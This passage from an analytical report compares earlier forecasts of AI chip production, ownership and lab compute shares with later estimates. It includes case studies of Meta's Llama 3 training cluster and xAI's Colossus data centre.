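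But the chips had grown. Nvidia's B200 and B300, which displaced the H100 during 2025, each contain about twice as much silicon. If each counts as two H100-sized pieces, the silicon area Nvidia sold doubled between those two periods, and computing power per unit of area rose 1.4-fold. Leaving out the H20, a slowed-down chip that Nvidia designed for China, changes the factors to 2.4 and 1.2. Dean's factor of 1.35 for efficiency falls between the two results, and his 1.65 for area is below both. His allowance for newer chips being harder to make was unnecessary at Nvidia, which supplied more than 60% of the computing power in both years.

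By the same count, Epoch AI's 2024 range of 2.6 to 4 million H100-sized chips was too low for 2025. Nvidia sold 4.8 million H100-sized pieces in the first nine months of that year, not counting the H20. Part of the miss comes from the range's base of 2 million H100s, since Nvidia's 2024 sales already equaled about 3.1 million. The range described average growth up to 2030, so one fast year does not refute it.

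A forecast that counts only chips can miss growth in computing power. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom, which supplies Google with its TPUs, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, almost the same number as a year earlier. The total computing power shipped rose over that year from 0.8 million to 2 million H100-equivalents.

### How far to trust the sales figures

The 2025 forecast error is about as large as the uncertainty in the figures used to measure it. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* page says that most of its 90% intervals for individual entries extend a factor of about 1.5 above and below the central estimate. Nvidia's intervals are narrower because the company reports its revenue and has disclosed some shipments. Even if the true value of every Nvidia entry for the first nine months of 2025 were at the same end of its interval, the Nvidia total would change by less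 than 20%.

Epoch AI is least confident in its estimate for Amazon. According to its *AI Chip Sales Documentation*, Epoch AI estimates that two data centres built for Anthropic hold 1.3 million of Amazon's Trainium2 chips, and guesses that these are about half of all the Trainium2 chips Amazon has deployed. As a partial check, Omdia estimated that Amazon deployed 1.3 million of its own AI chips in 2024, compared with 1.5 million in Epoch AI's entries. Trainium2 made up only 10% of world output in the first nine months of 2025, so if Epoch AI's figure were twice the true number, correcting it would lower the total by 5%.

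Dean's 6% error for 2024 is therefore too small to distinguish from zero. His forecast of 11 million for 2025 is near the lower end of the range consistent with the sales data, so it was probably too low. The comparison is also not fully independent, because Epoch AI is checking its own 2024 forecast and thanked Dean for feedback on its 2026 article.

A larger uncertainty comes from the delay between selling a chip and switching it on. The cloud company CoreWeave said in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and by the end of the year it said weeks. But the delay can be longer, because Nvidia can record a sale when it delivers chips to a server maker, before the data-centre operator receives them. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025 if the delay was one quarter, and about 12 million if it was two.

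Dean's forecast did not allow for the delay between producing chips and running them. His figure of 18 million is 1.1 to 1.5 times the 12 to 16 million chips that were running, though slightly below the number sold. Because the stock triples every year, each extra quarter of delay lowers the number of running chips by a fifth to a quarter. Estimates of FLOP that start from recent chip production therefore need a factor for this delay.

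### Who owned the chips

Forecasters relied mainly on Omdia's estimates of purchases to predict how the chips would be divided among buyers. Omdia estimated that Meta received nearly a quarter of the H100s that went to major companies in 2023. Epoch AI mentioned that share when it assumed that a single laboratory owned 10 to 40% of the world's data-centre GPUs. For 2024, Dean used Omdia's estimates of AI server spending: $32 billion at Microsoft, $26 billion at Amazon, $22 billion at Google, $20 billion at Meta and $7 billion at xAI.

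Spending is a poor substitute for chip counts, and a forecast that divided the world's chips in proportion to spending would have put Microsoft ahead of Google. Dean estimated that Google gained the equivalent of 1 million H100s from its $22 billion, while Microsoft gained 800,000 from $32 billion. Google designs its own chips and paid about $22,000 per H100-equivalent, whereas Microsoft bought almost everything from Nvidia and paid about $39,000.

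For 2025, Dean's estimates of the chips each company already owned, plus the purchases he expected, imply fleets of 4.0 million H100-equivalents at Google, 2.7 million at Meta and 1.5 million at xAI. Epoch AI puts Google at about 5 million and Meta at 2.3 million at the end of that year. xAI, which mostly uses chips it owns, had about 0.6 million. Dean's figures were therefore 0.8, 1.2 and 2.4 times the later ones. His allotments left too few chips for everyone else because he overestimated Meta's and xAI's fleets and underestimated total production. His figure for xAI depended on about $30 billion of announced spending that had not turned into running chips by the end of the year.

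The largest owners did increase their share of the supply. According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone owned about a quarter, which is below Epoch AI's estimate of 33% for the start of 2024 but within that estimate's range of 20 to 50%. Dean expected Google's share to fall from 21% at the end of 2024 to 18% three years later, but so far it has probably risen.

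Epoch AI's range of 10 to 40% was therefore reasonable for chip ownership. Epoch AI assigns chips to owners using analysts' estimates, company statements and financial reports, so the shares are less certain than the totals.

### Who used them

OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their chips, so shares of chip ownership don't show how many they use. OpenAI first rented from Microsoft and later added Oracle, CoreWeave, Google and Amazon. Anthropic rents mainly from Amazon and Google. Its largest site at the end of 2025 was an Amazon campus in Indiana with Trainium2 chips equivalent to about 500,000 H100s. Microsoft and Amazon build data centres for the two developers and also hold stakes in them.

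Companies can also gain computing power by renting existing chips. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent the whole of xAI's first large data centre, with about 300,000 H100-equivalents. Meta, which owns a very large fleet of chips, began renting more from Google, Oracle and CoreWeave in late 2025. Adding the chips listed by owner to those listed by user would therefore count many chips twice.

The parent companies that do own their chips use them for much else. Google says that about half of its computing power for machine learning goes to its cloud business, which serves outside customers as well as companies that use Google's own models. Google and Meta both run large recommendation systems, which choose the posts, videos and advertisements that people see. What a forecaster needs for the chain is the computing power of the laboratory inside the company. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users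 explorer* (2026) gives estimates for five laboratories at the end of 2025:

| Laboratory | H100-equivalents in use | 90% range | Share of the 20 million sold | Share of 16 million running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million | 9% | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million | 8% | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million | 6% | 7% |
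| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million | 5% | 6% |
| xAI (now SpaceXAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million | 3% | 4% |

The shares come from dividing by the two totals. Epoch AI's own estimate, allowing for a longer delay, was that OpenAI had 10 to 15% of running chips. It estimated that OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15 to 20%. The five laboratories combined probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power. Epoch AI suggests that the rest may go partly to smaller developers of language models, companies that run freely available models, and AI for images, biology, robotics and recommendations.

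OpenAI's figure is firmer than the others because the company disclosed the power capacity of its data centres, which was 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converted these into chips by assuming a mix of Nvidia models. As a check, it divided OpenAI's reported $16 billion of cloud spending in 2025 by plausible rental prices and got a broadly similar number. The estimate leaves out the chips Microsoft uses to serve OpenAI's models to its own customers. These might add about 25%, but OpenAI does not control them and could not use them for training.

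Epoch AI's range of 10 to 40% was for GPUs "owned by a single lab", and it fails because it treats a laboratory and its parent company as one. At the end of 2025, OpenAI was near the bottom of the range and Anthropic, on Epoch AI's central estimates, was below it. The 33% share used to calculate the ceiling for the largest run is further off. Google DeepMind used 8 to 10% of the world's chips, three to four times less, and even the top of its range combined with a long installation delay would raise that only to 21%. The two figures are for dates two years apart, and a ceiling is meant to describe what Google could do if it took chips away from advertising and cloud customers. Still, the gap is far larger than the uncertainty in the estimates, unlike any of Dean's errors in world production.

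Dean fared better because he forecast the share that the leading developer would use. Testing him takes some interpolation, since OpenAI's disclosures describe the end of each year and his shares cover periods of eight months. If OpenAI's computing power grew at a steady rate during 2025, the values at the middle of each period were as follows:

| | October 2024 to May 2025 | July 2025 to February 2026 |
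|---|---|---|
| World stock, forecast and estimate | 10 million; 7.8 million | 18 million; about 18 million |
| OpenAI's share, forecast and estimate | 6%; 5.6% | 9%; 7.6% |
| OpenAI's chips, forecast and estimate | 600,000; 440,000 | 1.62 million; 1.36 million |
| Error ratio for OpenAI's chips | 1.4 | 1.2 |

Most of the excess comes from the world stock of chips in the earlier period and from OpenAI's share of it in the later one. Measuring OpenAI's shares against running chips instead of sales, with a delay of one quarter, raises them to about 8% and 10%, which makes Dean's figures of 6% and 9% slightly too low. The 90% range for OpenAI's computing power at the end of 2025 runs from 28% below the central figure to 25% above it, which is wide enough to cover the error ratio of 1.2.

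His next figure, for April 2026 to March 2027, is 14% of 38 million H100-equivalents, or 5.3 million. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold in each of the two previous years, and in May 2026 Epoch AI expected roughly fourfold growth again, partly because OpenAI planned to triple its spending on computing to $50 billion. That would give OpenAI about 7 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026, or 12 to 14% of the world stock if that stock reaches 50 to 60 million by then.

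Dean assumed in the forecast that OpenAI would be the leading company, which has become less certain. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a page of recent findings, Anthropic's spending on computing is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

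## Why did Meta train Llama 3 on only 16,000 GPUs?

Meta planned to own 350,000 H100s by the end of 2024, but it trained its largest model of that year, Llama 3.1 405B, on no more than 16,384.

Meta's 16,000-GPU run was large for its time. Rahman (2024), in *AI training cluster sizes increased by more than 20x since 2016*, compared it with a network that Google trained on 800 GPUs in 2016, a twentieth as many. Google used more chips for Gemini Ultra than Meta did for Llama 3, but did not report the number. GPT-4's cluster of about 25,000 A100s also had more chips than Meta's, though it was only about half as powerful.

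### The cluster and the run

Meta (2024) announced two new clusters in March 2024, each with 24,576 H100s. It connected one with Ethernet and the other with InfiniBand, a rival networking technology, to learn which would suit larger clusters. Meta trained the 405B model on the Ethernet cluster and the smaller Llama 3 models on the InfiniBand cluster.

The Ethernet cluster has three layers, with 16 GPUs in each rack, 192 racks in each pod of 3,072 GPUs, and eight pods in one building. GPUs in the same pod can all communicate at full speed, but the links between pods have only a seventh of the capacity needed for full speed. A run on 16,384 GPUs needs more than five pods, so Meta's Llama team arranged the work to send as little data as possible between pods.

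Meta split the model across 128 GPUs and ran 128 such copies in parallel. At each step, every copy processed 16 passages of 8,192 tokens (words or pieces of words), and the copies combined their results before the next step. Each step covered about 16 million tokens, and the whole run covered 15.6 trillion. Training takes about six FLOP per token for each parameter (an adjustable number in the model). With 405 billion parameters, that gives the 3.8e25 FLOP that Meta published.

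### How long did the run last?

Published figures for the length of the run range from 54 to 89 days. Notebookcheck, a technology news site, wrote that Meta spent "over 54 days" on pre-training, but *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* gives 54 days as the "snapshot period" over which the team counted interruptions. Epoch AI gave 72 days in its 2024 study, but the current table behind its trend in training times gives 89 days for Llama 3.1 405B. The same table lists 72 days for an older model, Llama 2 70B, so the 2024 study may have used the wrong model's figure.

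Meta's count of GPU-hours offers an independent check. According to Microsoft's *Meta Llama 3.1 70B*, a catalogue page that reproduces Meta's model card, Meta used 30.84 million H100-hours to train the 405B model. If 16,384 GPUs worked the whole time, that is 78 days. (Notebookcheck gave 39.3 million hours for the 405B model, but that is the total for all three model sizes.)

Each candidate length also implies a utilisation. Nvidia rates the H100 at 989 trillion FLOP per second with 16-bit numbers, so 16,384 of them could perform 1.6e19 FLOP per second at peak. Dividing 3.8e25 by that speed and by the seconds in the run gives these values:

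| Length | Where the figure comes from | Utilisation it implies |
|---|---|---|
| 54 days | Period over which Meta counted interruptions | 50% |
| 72 days | Epoch AI's 2024 study | 38% |
| 78 days | GPU-hours divided by 16,384 GPUs | 35% |
| 89 days | Epoch AI's current table | 30% |

The run must have lasted longer than 54 days. Finishing in that time would have required 50% utilisation, but the highest the Llama team measured was 43%. A 54-day run would also account for only 21 million of the 30.84 million GPU-hours.

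The other three lengths are all possible. At the speed the team measured on 16,384 GPUs, 3.8e25 FLOP takes 67 days without a pause, so a 72-day run would leave 7% of the time for interruptions. About 2.5 million GPU-hours would then have gone to something else, perhaps post-training. The run could have lasted 89 days if it used fewer GPUs at first. The team measured utilisation on 8,192 GPUs as well as on 16,384, and three weeks on 8,192 followed by 68 days on 16,384 would add up to both 89 days and 30.84 million GPU-hours. The best estimate is 78 days, with a plausible range of 72 to 89.

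### Utilisation and interruptions

Over the whole run, the chips performed about 35% of the FLOP they could have performed at peak speed. The Llama team reported 38 to 43% for periods of normal operation, and said that more than 90% of the elapsed time went to useful training. Multiplying the 41% they measured on 16,384 GPUs by 90% gives 37%, close to the 35% calculated from GPU-hours. The final stage, in which the model trained on passages of up to 128,000 tokens, ran at 38% before accounting for interruptions and would lower the average a little further.

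The team counted 466 interruptions in the 54 days. Of these, 47 were planned, for example to update software. The other 419 came without warning, about one every three hours:

| Cause | Unplanned interruptions |
|---|---|
| Faulty GPU | 148 |
| GPU memory | 72 |
| Other GPU faults | 48 |
| Software bugs | 54 |
| Network switches and cables | 35 |
| Unplanned server maintenance | 32 |
| Everything else | 30 |

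GPUs caused 268 of the 419 unplanned interruptions, or 64%. The Llama team reported 58.7% because they listed faulty GPUs as 30.1% of the total, but faulty GPUs caused 148 of the 419, which is 35%. The team attributed about 78% of all the interruptions to hardware.

One broken GPU can stop all the others, because every copy of the model must finish the current step before any copy can begin the next. A slow GPU can hold up thousands of others for the same reason. The team regularly saved the state of the model so that they could restart from a recent point, and they automated restarts so well that staff had to make a significant intervention only three times in 54 days. The chips also ran 1 to 2% slower in the heat of the day.

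Training runs are interrupted more often when they use more chips. According to *TrainMover* (2024), a paper on software that keeps training going when hardware fails, Meta reported an average of 7.9 hours between failures for a job on 1,024 GPUs and 2.7 hours for Llama 3. The 2.7 hours roughly matches the Llama team's count only if planned interruptions are included. The Llama 3 run used 16 times as many GPUs but failed only about three times as often, so the hardware or the software around it must have been more reliable.

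### What chip supply would have predicted

No forecaster published a prediction of the Llama 3 cluster's size. The calculation below applies Epoch AI's 2024 assumptions to Meta in hindsight, so it can show which step fails but is not a forecast.

Omdia counted 650,000 H100s shipped to large companies by the end of 2023, and about a quarter of them, or 162,500, went to Meta. If Meta had trained one model on 80% of its chips, the share Epoch AI assumed for the best-supplied company, the run would have used 130,000. Meta used 16,384, so the predicted size was 7.9 times the actual one.

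Almost all the error comes from the assumption that one training run uses 80% of a company's chips. Meta's run used 11% of the 150,000 H100s in Omdia's figure for the company. The other assumption, that one company gets a quarter of the chips, is close to correct by construction because it comes from the same Omdia data, which put Meta's share at 23%.

Most of the H100s in Meta's later fleet arrived too late to train Llama 3, so comparing the run with that fleet would exaggerate the gap. Meta said its infrastructure would "include" 350,000 H100s by the end of 2024, which suggests a total, enough to fill fourteen clusters of 24,576. The Next Platform (2024), a publication on high-end computing, calculated twenty clusters because it treated the 350,000 as new purchases on top of the 150,000 Meta already had.

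### Where the other GPUs were

The two clusters announced in March 2024 make it possible to divide the gap into stages:

| Stage | H100s | Reduction from the stage above |
|---|---|---|
| Calculated from chip supply | 130,000 | |
| In the two announced clusters | 49,152 | 2.6 times |
| In the Ethernet cluster | 24,576 | 2 times |
| In the run | 16,384 | 1.5 times |

The largest reduction came from H100s that were never in a cluster that could have trained Llama 3. Meta did not publish what those chips were doing, but many probably served its recommendation systems and other products. In March 2024 it said it ran AI models hundreds of trillions of times a day.

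Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 Meta owned about 2.3 million H100-equivalents and its AI laboratory used about 1 million, or 43%. If the laboratory had the same share at the start of 2024, it would have had about 70,000 of the 162,500 H100s in the calculation. That would account for a factor of 1.9 out of the 2.6. The comparison is rough because the ratio comes from two years later and the laboratory's chips may include some that Meta rented.

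The remaining factor of 1.4 could come from chips that Meta had received but not installed. When Meta announced the clusters on 12 March 2024, it was already training Llama 3 on the Ethernet one, probably the 405B model, because the smaller models used InfiniBand. Chips shipped at the end of December therefore had at most ten weeks to be installed, and installation still took CoreWeave about three months in May 2025. World sales of AI chips grew so fast in 2023 that 40 to 50% of them came in the last quarter. If Meta's deliveries followed the same pattern, nearly half of its 150,000 H100s may not have been running when training began. Installation delays and the use of chips for recommendations could each explain most of the factor of 2.6, and the published figures don't show how much each contributed.

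#### The size of one network

Each cluster was a single network in a single building, and the two networks used different technologies. Google had already trained Gemini Ultra across several data centres, so Meta could in principle have combined its clusters, but that would have been much harder than training on one.

Getting even one cluster of this size to perform well was difficult. When Meta's engineers first tested how fast GPUs could exchange data, small clusters reached more than 90% of the ideal speed, while large ones ranged from 10 to 90%. The large clusters matched the small ones only after the engineers changed how their scheduler assigned jobs to GPUs and how the network routed traffic.

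Failures would have made a run on 130,000 GPUs harder still. At Llama 3's failure rate per GPU, such a run would stop after about every 20 minutes of work. Llama 3's run lost less than 10% of its time, or at most about 17 minutes per interruption. If recovery took that long on the larger cluster, the run could lose nearly half its time. Meta would have needed faster recovery or more reliable hardware to make a cluster that size worthwhile.

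#### The unused third of the cluster

Meta's Llama team did not say why it left a third of the cluster out of the run. The network was probably not the obstacle, since the team also reported running the full cluster successfully.

The way Meta divided the work suggests a modest technical reason. Each training step covered 2,048 passages, and 128 copies of the model processed 16 passages each. The whole cluster had room for 192 copies, but 2,048 passages can't be divided equally among 192. Meta could have changed the number of passages, so this was only an inconvenience. Adding GPUs also lowered efficiency slightly. Going from 8,192 to 16,384 GPUs with the same number of tokens per step reduced utilisation from 43% to 41%, because each copy had fewer passages to process at once.

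Meta had other uses for the remaining GPUs. It built the clusters for research and development as well as for Llama 3. A large run also benefits from having spare machines nearby to replace broken ones.

#### The choice of model size

The Llama team says it started with a budget of 3.8e25 FLOP and then worked out which model would make the best use of it. This suggests that Meta didn't simply want a model of this size.

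Meta trained many small models, with 40 million to 16 billion parameters, on budgets from 6e18 to 1e22 FLOP. The team found the model size that gave the best predictions for each budget, then fitted a formula for the best number of training tokens, which grows roughly with the square root of the budget. Extrapolating to 3.8e25 FLOP gave 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens. Meta chose 405 billion parameters and trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. The team found that small changes in size near the best one hardly affected the result.

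The team's formula can be used to estimate what a much larger budget would have required, though not to explain why the budget was 3.8e25 FLOP. If 130,000 GPUs had trained for as long as the 16,384 did, at the same utilisation, they would have performed 3e26 FLOP. By the formula, the best model for that budget would have had about 1.1 trillion parameters and trained on about 50 trillion tokens. Meta's corpus had about 15 trillion, and Epoch AI knew of no text dataset much larger than that in 2024. A run eight times larger would therefore have needed far more data, or repeated use of the same data, and would have produced a model far more expensive to serve.

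Meta could have done the same computation on more chips in less time. At the same utilisation, 130,000 GPUs would have finished in 10 days. But Meta would have had to install and connect those chips first, so training for 78 days on a cluster that already worked was easier. A developer chooses its FLOP budget and its number of chips separately, and Meta's published figures explain its number of chips better than its FLOP budget.

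### Llama 4 and Behemoth

Meta soon had larger clusters. In an October 2024 blog post, Meta (2024) wrote that it was training its models on two clusters of 24,000 GPUs. Later that month Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told investors that Llama 4 was training on a cluster "bigger than 100,000 H100s". The two statements may refer to different hardware, since the blog post's figure matches the size of clusters Meta had announced seven months earlier.

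Zuckerberg's figure matches the 100,000 H100-equivalents that Aschenbrenner had forecast for the largest training cluster of 2024. It does not show that any single run used that many chips, and Meta's later publications suggest that none of the disclosed runs did.

Meta released two Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick, in April 2025. Their model card lists 5 million H100-hours for Scout and 2.38 million for Maverick, together about a quarter of what Llama 3.1 405B took. A cluster of 100,000 H100s would have delivered those hours in about three days. Both are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, so they need fewer FLOP than their size suggests.

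Meta also announced a much larger model, Behemoth, which was still training. It reported using 32,000 GPUs for Behemoth's pre-training, a third of the cluster Zuckerberg had described. This was Meta's largest known run, and it used about 9% of the 350,000 H100s that Meta had planned to own by the end of 2024. Llama 3 had used about 11% of Meta's 150,000 H100s a year earlier.

Epoch AI estimated that Behemoth's training took 5.2e25 FLOP, based on the 288 billion parameters it uses per token and 30 trillion tokens of data. That is 1.4 times the compute of Llama 3.1 405B's run. If each GPU sustained about the same speed as in Llama 3's training, 32,000 GPUs would take about 47 days and 100,000 would take about 15. Meta probably used the larger cluster the rest of the time for experiments, smaller models, post-training or products, but it has not published how it divided the time.

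Behemoth never became a product. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2025 that Meta had postponed its release because engineers were struggling to improve it enough. In July, the New York Times reported that Meta had finished training the model but stopped running new tests on it after setting up Superintelligence Labs, whose leaders had discussed abandoning it. Meta did not publish a final FLOP count, so 5.2e25 is an outside estimate based on what Meta disclosed during training.

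## How did xAI's Colossus compare with the forecasts?

Colossus is a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, that xAI built in 2024 to train its Grok language models. By Epoch AI's estimates, xAI had about a quarter of Meta's computing power at the end of that year. Yet it trained one model on 100,000 GPUs, six times as many as Meta had used for Llama 3.1 405B.

### When the chips started running

xAI had trained an earlier model, Grok 2, on 20,000 H100s that it rented from Oracle. According to Epoch AI, it tried to work with Oracle again for Grok 3, then decided that buying its own chips would be faster. It took over a vacant factory that had belonged to the appliance maker Electrolux and filled it with 100,000 H100s. Nvidia, which supplied the GPUs and the network, put the building time at 122 days.

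Accounts of the opening date differ. Elon Musk announced in July 2024 that training had started in Memphis, and the newsletter article Measured AI's *xAI's Colossus Cluster* dates the whole 100,000-GPU machine to that month. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*, the database entry for the site, gives a slower build-up, based on satellite images, company statements and regulatory filings:

| Date | H100-equivalents | IT power | What happened |
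|---|---|---|---|
| 24 April 2024 | 0 | 0 MW | Work began on the factory |
| 11 August 2024 | 25,000 | 35 MW | First part running |
| 2 September 2024 | 100,000 | 139 MW | First phase complete |
| 17 February 2025 | 200,000 | 278 MW | 150,000 H100s and 50,000 H200s running |
| 22 July 2025 | 276,000 | 340 MW | xAI added 30,000 B200s |
| 17 September 2025 | 209,000 | 268 MW | xAI removed some of the chillers |
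| 7 November 2025 | 276,000 | 340 MW | Full capacity again |

Musk's announcement and Epoch AI's dates can both be right, because training can begin on a small part of a cluster. Nvidia said that training began 19 days after the first rack of equipment arrived. By Epoch AI's dates, Colossus did not have 100,000 working GPUs until more than a month after the July announcement, and on 11 August it had only 25,000. The 122 days also fit these dates, since counting from 24 April gives 24 August, between the entries for 25,000 and 100,000 GPUs.

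Sources also disagree on when the second phase was complete. Nvidia said in October 2024 that xAI was doubling the cluster to 200,000 GPUs. According to the Wikipedia article *Colossus (supercomputer)*, xAI announced that it had reached that size three months after deploying the first 100,000. Pilz and colleagues list Colossus as a 200,000-chip system deployed in 2024. Epoch AI dates the full 200,000 to February 2025, when xAI reported running jobs on more than 150,000 GPUs. For the end of 2024, Epoch AI interpolates, assuming that 40 to 95% of the second phase was running, which makes 140,000 to 195,000 GPUs in all.

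A cluster's capacity can also fall. Epoch AI lowered its estimate of Colossus's capacity by a quarter for September and October 2025, when satellite images showed that xAI had removed chillers before connecting a new substation. Supply forecasts don't account for this kind of loss.

### Aschenbrenner's figure for 2024

Aschenbrenner forecast that the largest training cluster would reach 100,000 H100-equivalents in 2024, and August is the month that best fits his method. Colossus reached that size on 2 September, so the error ratio is 1. Three weeks earlier, on 11 August, the largest site was a Google campus in Papillion, Nebraska, which Epoch AI estimates at 80,000 H100-equivalents. The ratio for that date is 1.25 if all the site's chips formed one cluster, and higher if they did not.

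His growth rate also held for the following year. Clusters growing 3.2-fold a year from 100,000 in August 2024 would reach about 180,000 in mid-February 2025 and 290,000 in late July. Colossus had 200,000 and 276,000 on those dates. He had also estimated that the 2024 cluster would hold 1 to 2% of that year's chip output. Its 100,000 were 1.9% of the 5.3 million H100-equivalents sold.

He was further off on power. He expected 100 megawatts, based on a round figure of 1 kilowatt per chip. That figure was too low, and the first phase needed 139 megawatts of IT power.

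This is weak evidence of foresight, because xAI was already fitting out the factory when Aschenbrenner published in June 2024. It is better evidence that he was right to describe a single cluster, because Colossus was one. Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou (2025), analysts who track data-centre construction, still called it the largest single working cluster in September 2025, excluding Google's. But Amazon's campus for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, had overtaken it as the largest site that June, with 300,000 H100-equivalents.

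### Why the build was so fast

According to Epoch AI, a company that spends about $3 billion on computing power usually waits one to two years for a data centre, and one that spends $10 billion to $30 billion usually waits two to three. Epoch AI estimates that the first phase of Colossus cost $5.3 billion and the first two phases together cost $10.5 billion. xAI finished the first phase in about four months and both in ten.

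Epoch AI counts the time from planning a project to releasing the model, while the 122 days exclude raising the money and ordering the chips. But xAI also beat the typical times on the longer measure, releasing Grok 3 in February 2025, ten months after work began on the site.

xAI saved much of the time by using an existing building. According to the Wikipedia article, Musk had first heard estimates of 18 to 24 months for a new data centre, so he looked for an empty building. xAI's work inside the factory was fast but not extraordinary. When Epoch AI dates data centres from satellite images, it assumes 150 days between a finished roof and first operation, to fit out the interior, install racks and connect the network. xAI started with the roof in place and had 100,000 GPUs running in about 130 days.

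xAI must also have secured many of its chips early. Buying tens of thousands of GPUs takes about half a year, by Epoch AI's estimate, which is longer than the whole first phase. Unless Nvidia moved xAI far up its queue, the company had ordered chips before it began work on the building.

Nvidia reported that its Ethernet network in Colossus sustained 95% of its possible data throughput while training a Grok model. Nvidia had an interest in this result, since Colossus was a showcase for the network. If that figure is representative, xAI avoided the erratic network speeds that Meta's engineers had to fix on their first large clusters.

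### Power and permits

Electricity was the harder problem. According to *Colossus 1 & 2*, a profile by the energy-project tracker Cleanview, utilities told Musk's team that a grid connection for the first cluster would take years. xAI instead began bringing in mobile gas generators in June 2024. Many developers of large data centres have since copied xAI by generating power on site.

In May 2025, the grid covered less than half of Colossus's peak demand. The site held 200,000 GPUs with an IT power of 278 megawatts, and with cooling and losses its peak demand would have been about 330 to 390 megawatts. Memphis's utility was supplying 150 megawatts, and gas turbines supplied most of the rest. xAI also installed 168 Tesla Megapacks, which are container-sized batteries.

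xAI's speed led to a legal dispute over its turbines. It received a permit for 15 of them in July 2025, ten months after the first phase was complete, but aerial photographs had shown as many as 35 on the site. The Southern Environmental Law Center, a legal advocacy group, appealed against the permit. xAI has since removed many of the turbines as the grid supply grew to 300 megawatts, and satellite images from May 2026 show 12 still there.

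xAI used the same approach for its next and much larger site, Colossus 2, and put the turbines across the state border in Mississippi. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* suggests that it may have done so to get approval faster. In April 2026 the Southern Environmental Law Center, the civil-rights organisation NAACP and the environmental law group Earthjustice sued, alleging that xAI was running turbines there without permits.

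On-site generation did not remove xAI's power constraint. *xAI's AI Factories*, published by the trade publication Data Center Frontier, describes the company's power supply as lagging behind its chips. For a supply forecast, a power shortage lengthens the delay between selling a chip and running it.

### A small company share and a large run share

Dean estimated that xAI gained about 200,000 of the 5 million H100-equivalents made in 2024, or 4%. Its share of all the AI chips in the world was 2% by his estimate and 3% by Epoch AI's later figures. Epoch AI's 2024 study had assumed that a single laboratory owned 10 to 40%, and even the low end of that range was more than twice xAI's share.

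The calculation that predicted 130,000 GPUs for Llama 3 can also be applied to xAI in hindsight. It uses the number of H100s that Nvidia had shipped by the end of August 2024. That was about 2 million, estimated by adding two-thirds of the shipments expected for 2024 to Omdia's count for the end of 2023. At that time xAI could use about 120,000 of them: 100,000 at Colossus and, assuming it had kept them, 20,000 from Oracle.

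| | Assumed | Meta, Llama 3.1 405B | xAI, Grok 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company share of H100s | 25% | 23% | 6% |
| Run share | 80% | 11% | 83% |
| Predicted GPUs in the run | | 130,000 | 400,000 |
| Actual GPUs in the run | | 16,384 | 100,000 |
| Error ratio | | 7.9 | 4.0 |

The method overestimated both runs, but the errors are in different steps, so no single correction would fix both predictions. Meta got the assumed share of the chips but used only a seventh of the assumed fraction of them for one run. xAI used slightly more than the assumed fraction of its chips but had only a quarter of the assumed share.

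xAI's 83% describes the moment when Grok 3's training began, which is also the moment to which Epoch AI's 80% applies. It fell as the second phase arrived. Epoch AI estimates that xAI had 203,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024, with a 90% range of 171,000 to 237,000. If Grok 3 stayed on the first 100,000 GPUs, its run share was by then about half. A job on 150,000 GPUs in February 2025 would have used about two-thirds of the fleet.

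xAI used half of its computing power for one training run, a far larger share than Meta used for Behemoth, and Meta's other businesses do not fully explain the gap. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2024 Meta owned chips equivalent to 829,000 H100s, of which 562,000 were running and 248,000 served its AI developers. Those developers therefore probably had slightly more computing power than all of xAI, although the estimate for them ranges from 124,000 to 480,000. Behemoth's 32,000 GPUs were 13% of what they had, and half would have been 124,000.

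xAI could concentrate its chips because it had built one large cluster for one main purpose and had few customers to serve. From the accounts of SpaceX, which later bought xAI, Epoch AI infers that xAI probably spent less in 2024 on computing power for customers than on research and development.

### How much computation went into Grok 3 and Grok 4?

A cluster's size does not determine how many FLOP a training run uses, so outsiders have to infer the figure for the Grok models. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 3 was the first model in its database trained with more than 1e26 FLOP. The main evidence for the exact amount is a post in which Musk wrote that Grok 3's pre-training had used ten times as much computing power as Grok 2's. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk confirms that Grok 3 is coming soon* concluded from the timing that xAI had used the 100,000 H100s at Colossus.

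Two rough calculations narrow the range. If Grok 2's 20,000 H100s ran for one to two months at the 35% utilisation of Meta's Llama 3 run, they performed 1.8e25 to 3.6e25 FLOP, and ten times that is 1.8e26 to 3.6e26. At the same utilisation, Colossus's 100,000 H100s could have performed at most about 3.7e26 FLOP between 2 September 2024 and early January 2025, when Musk announced the end of pre-training, or somewhat more if xAI also used GPUs from the second phase. Pre-training therefore probably took between 2e26 and 4e26 FLOP, 5 to 10 times as much as Llama 3.1 405B.

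xAI said it used ten times as much computing power on reinforcement learning for Grok 4, released in July 2025, as it had for Grok 3, according to Palazzolo's *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*. Reinforcement learning is the stage of post-training that rewards a model for reaching set goals. Epoch AI estimated that Grok 4 took 246 million H100-hours, based on what it knew about Grok 3 and assumptions about the increase. It puts the model's total at about 5e26 FLOP, which makes it the largest training run of known size.

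These two figures are hard to reconcile. At peak 16-bit speed, 246 million H100-hours would produce 8.8e26 FLOP, so a total of 5e26 would require 57% utilisation. Meta's run achieved about 35%. In other work, Epoch AI assumes 15 to 35% for pre-training and only 5 to 20% for reinforcement learning, where chips spend much of their time generating text, which uses them less efficiently.

| Assumption about the 246 million hours | FLOP |
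|---|---|
| 57% utilisation, as the published total implies | 5e26 |
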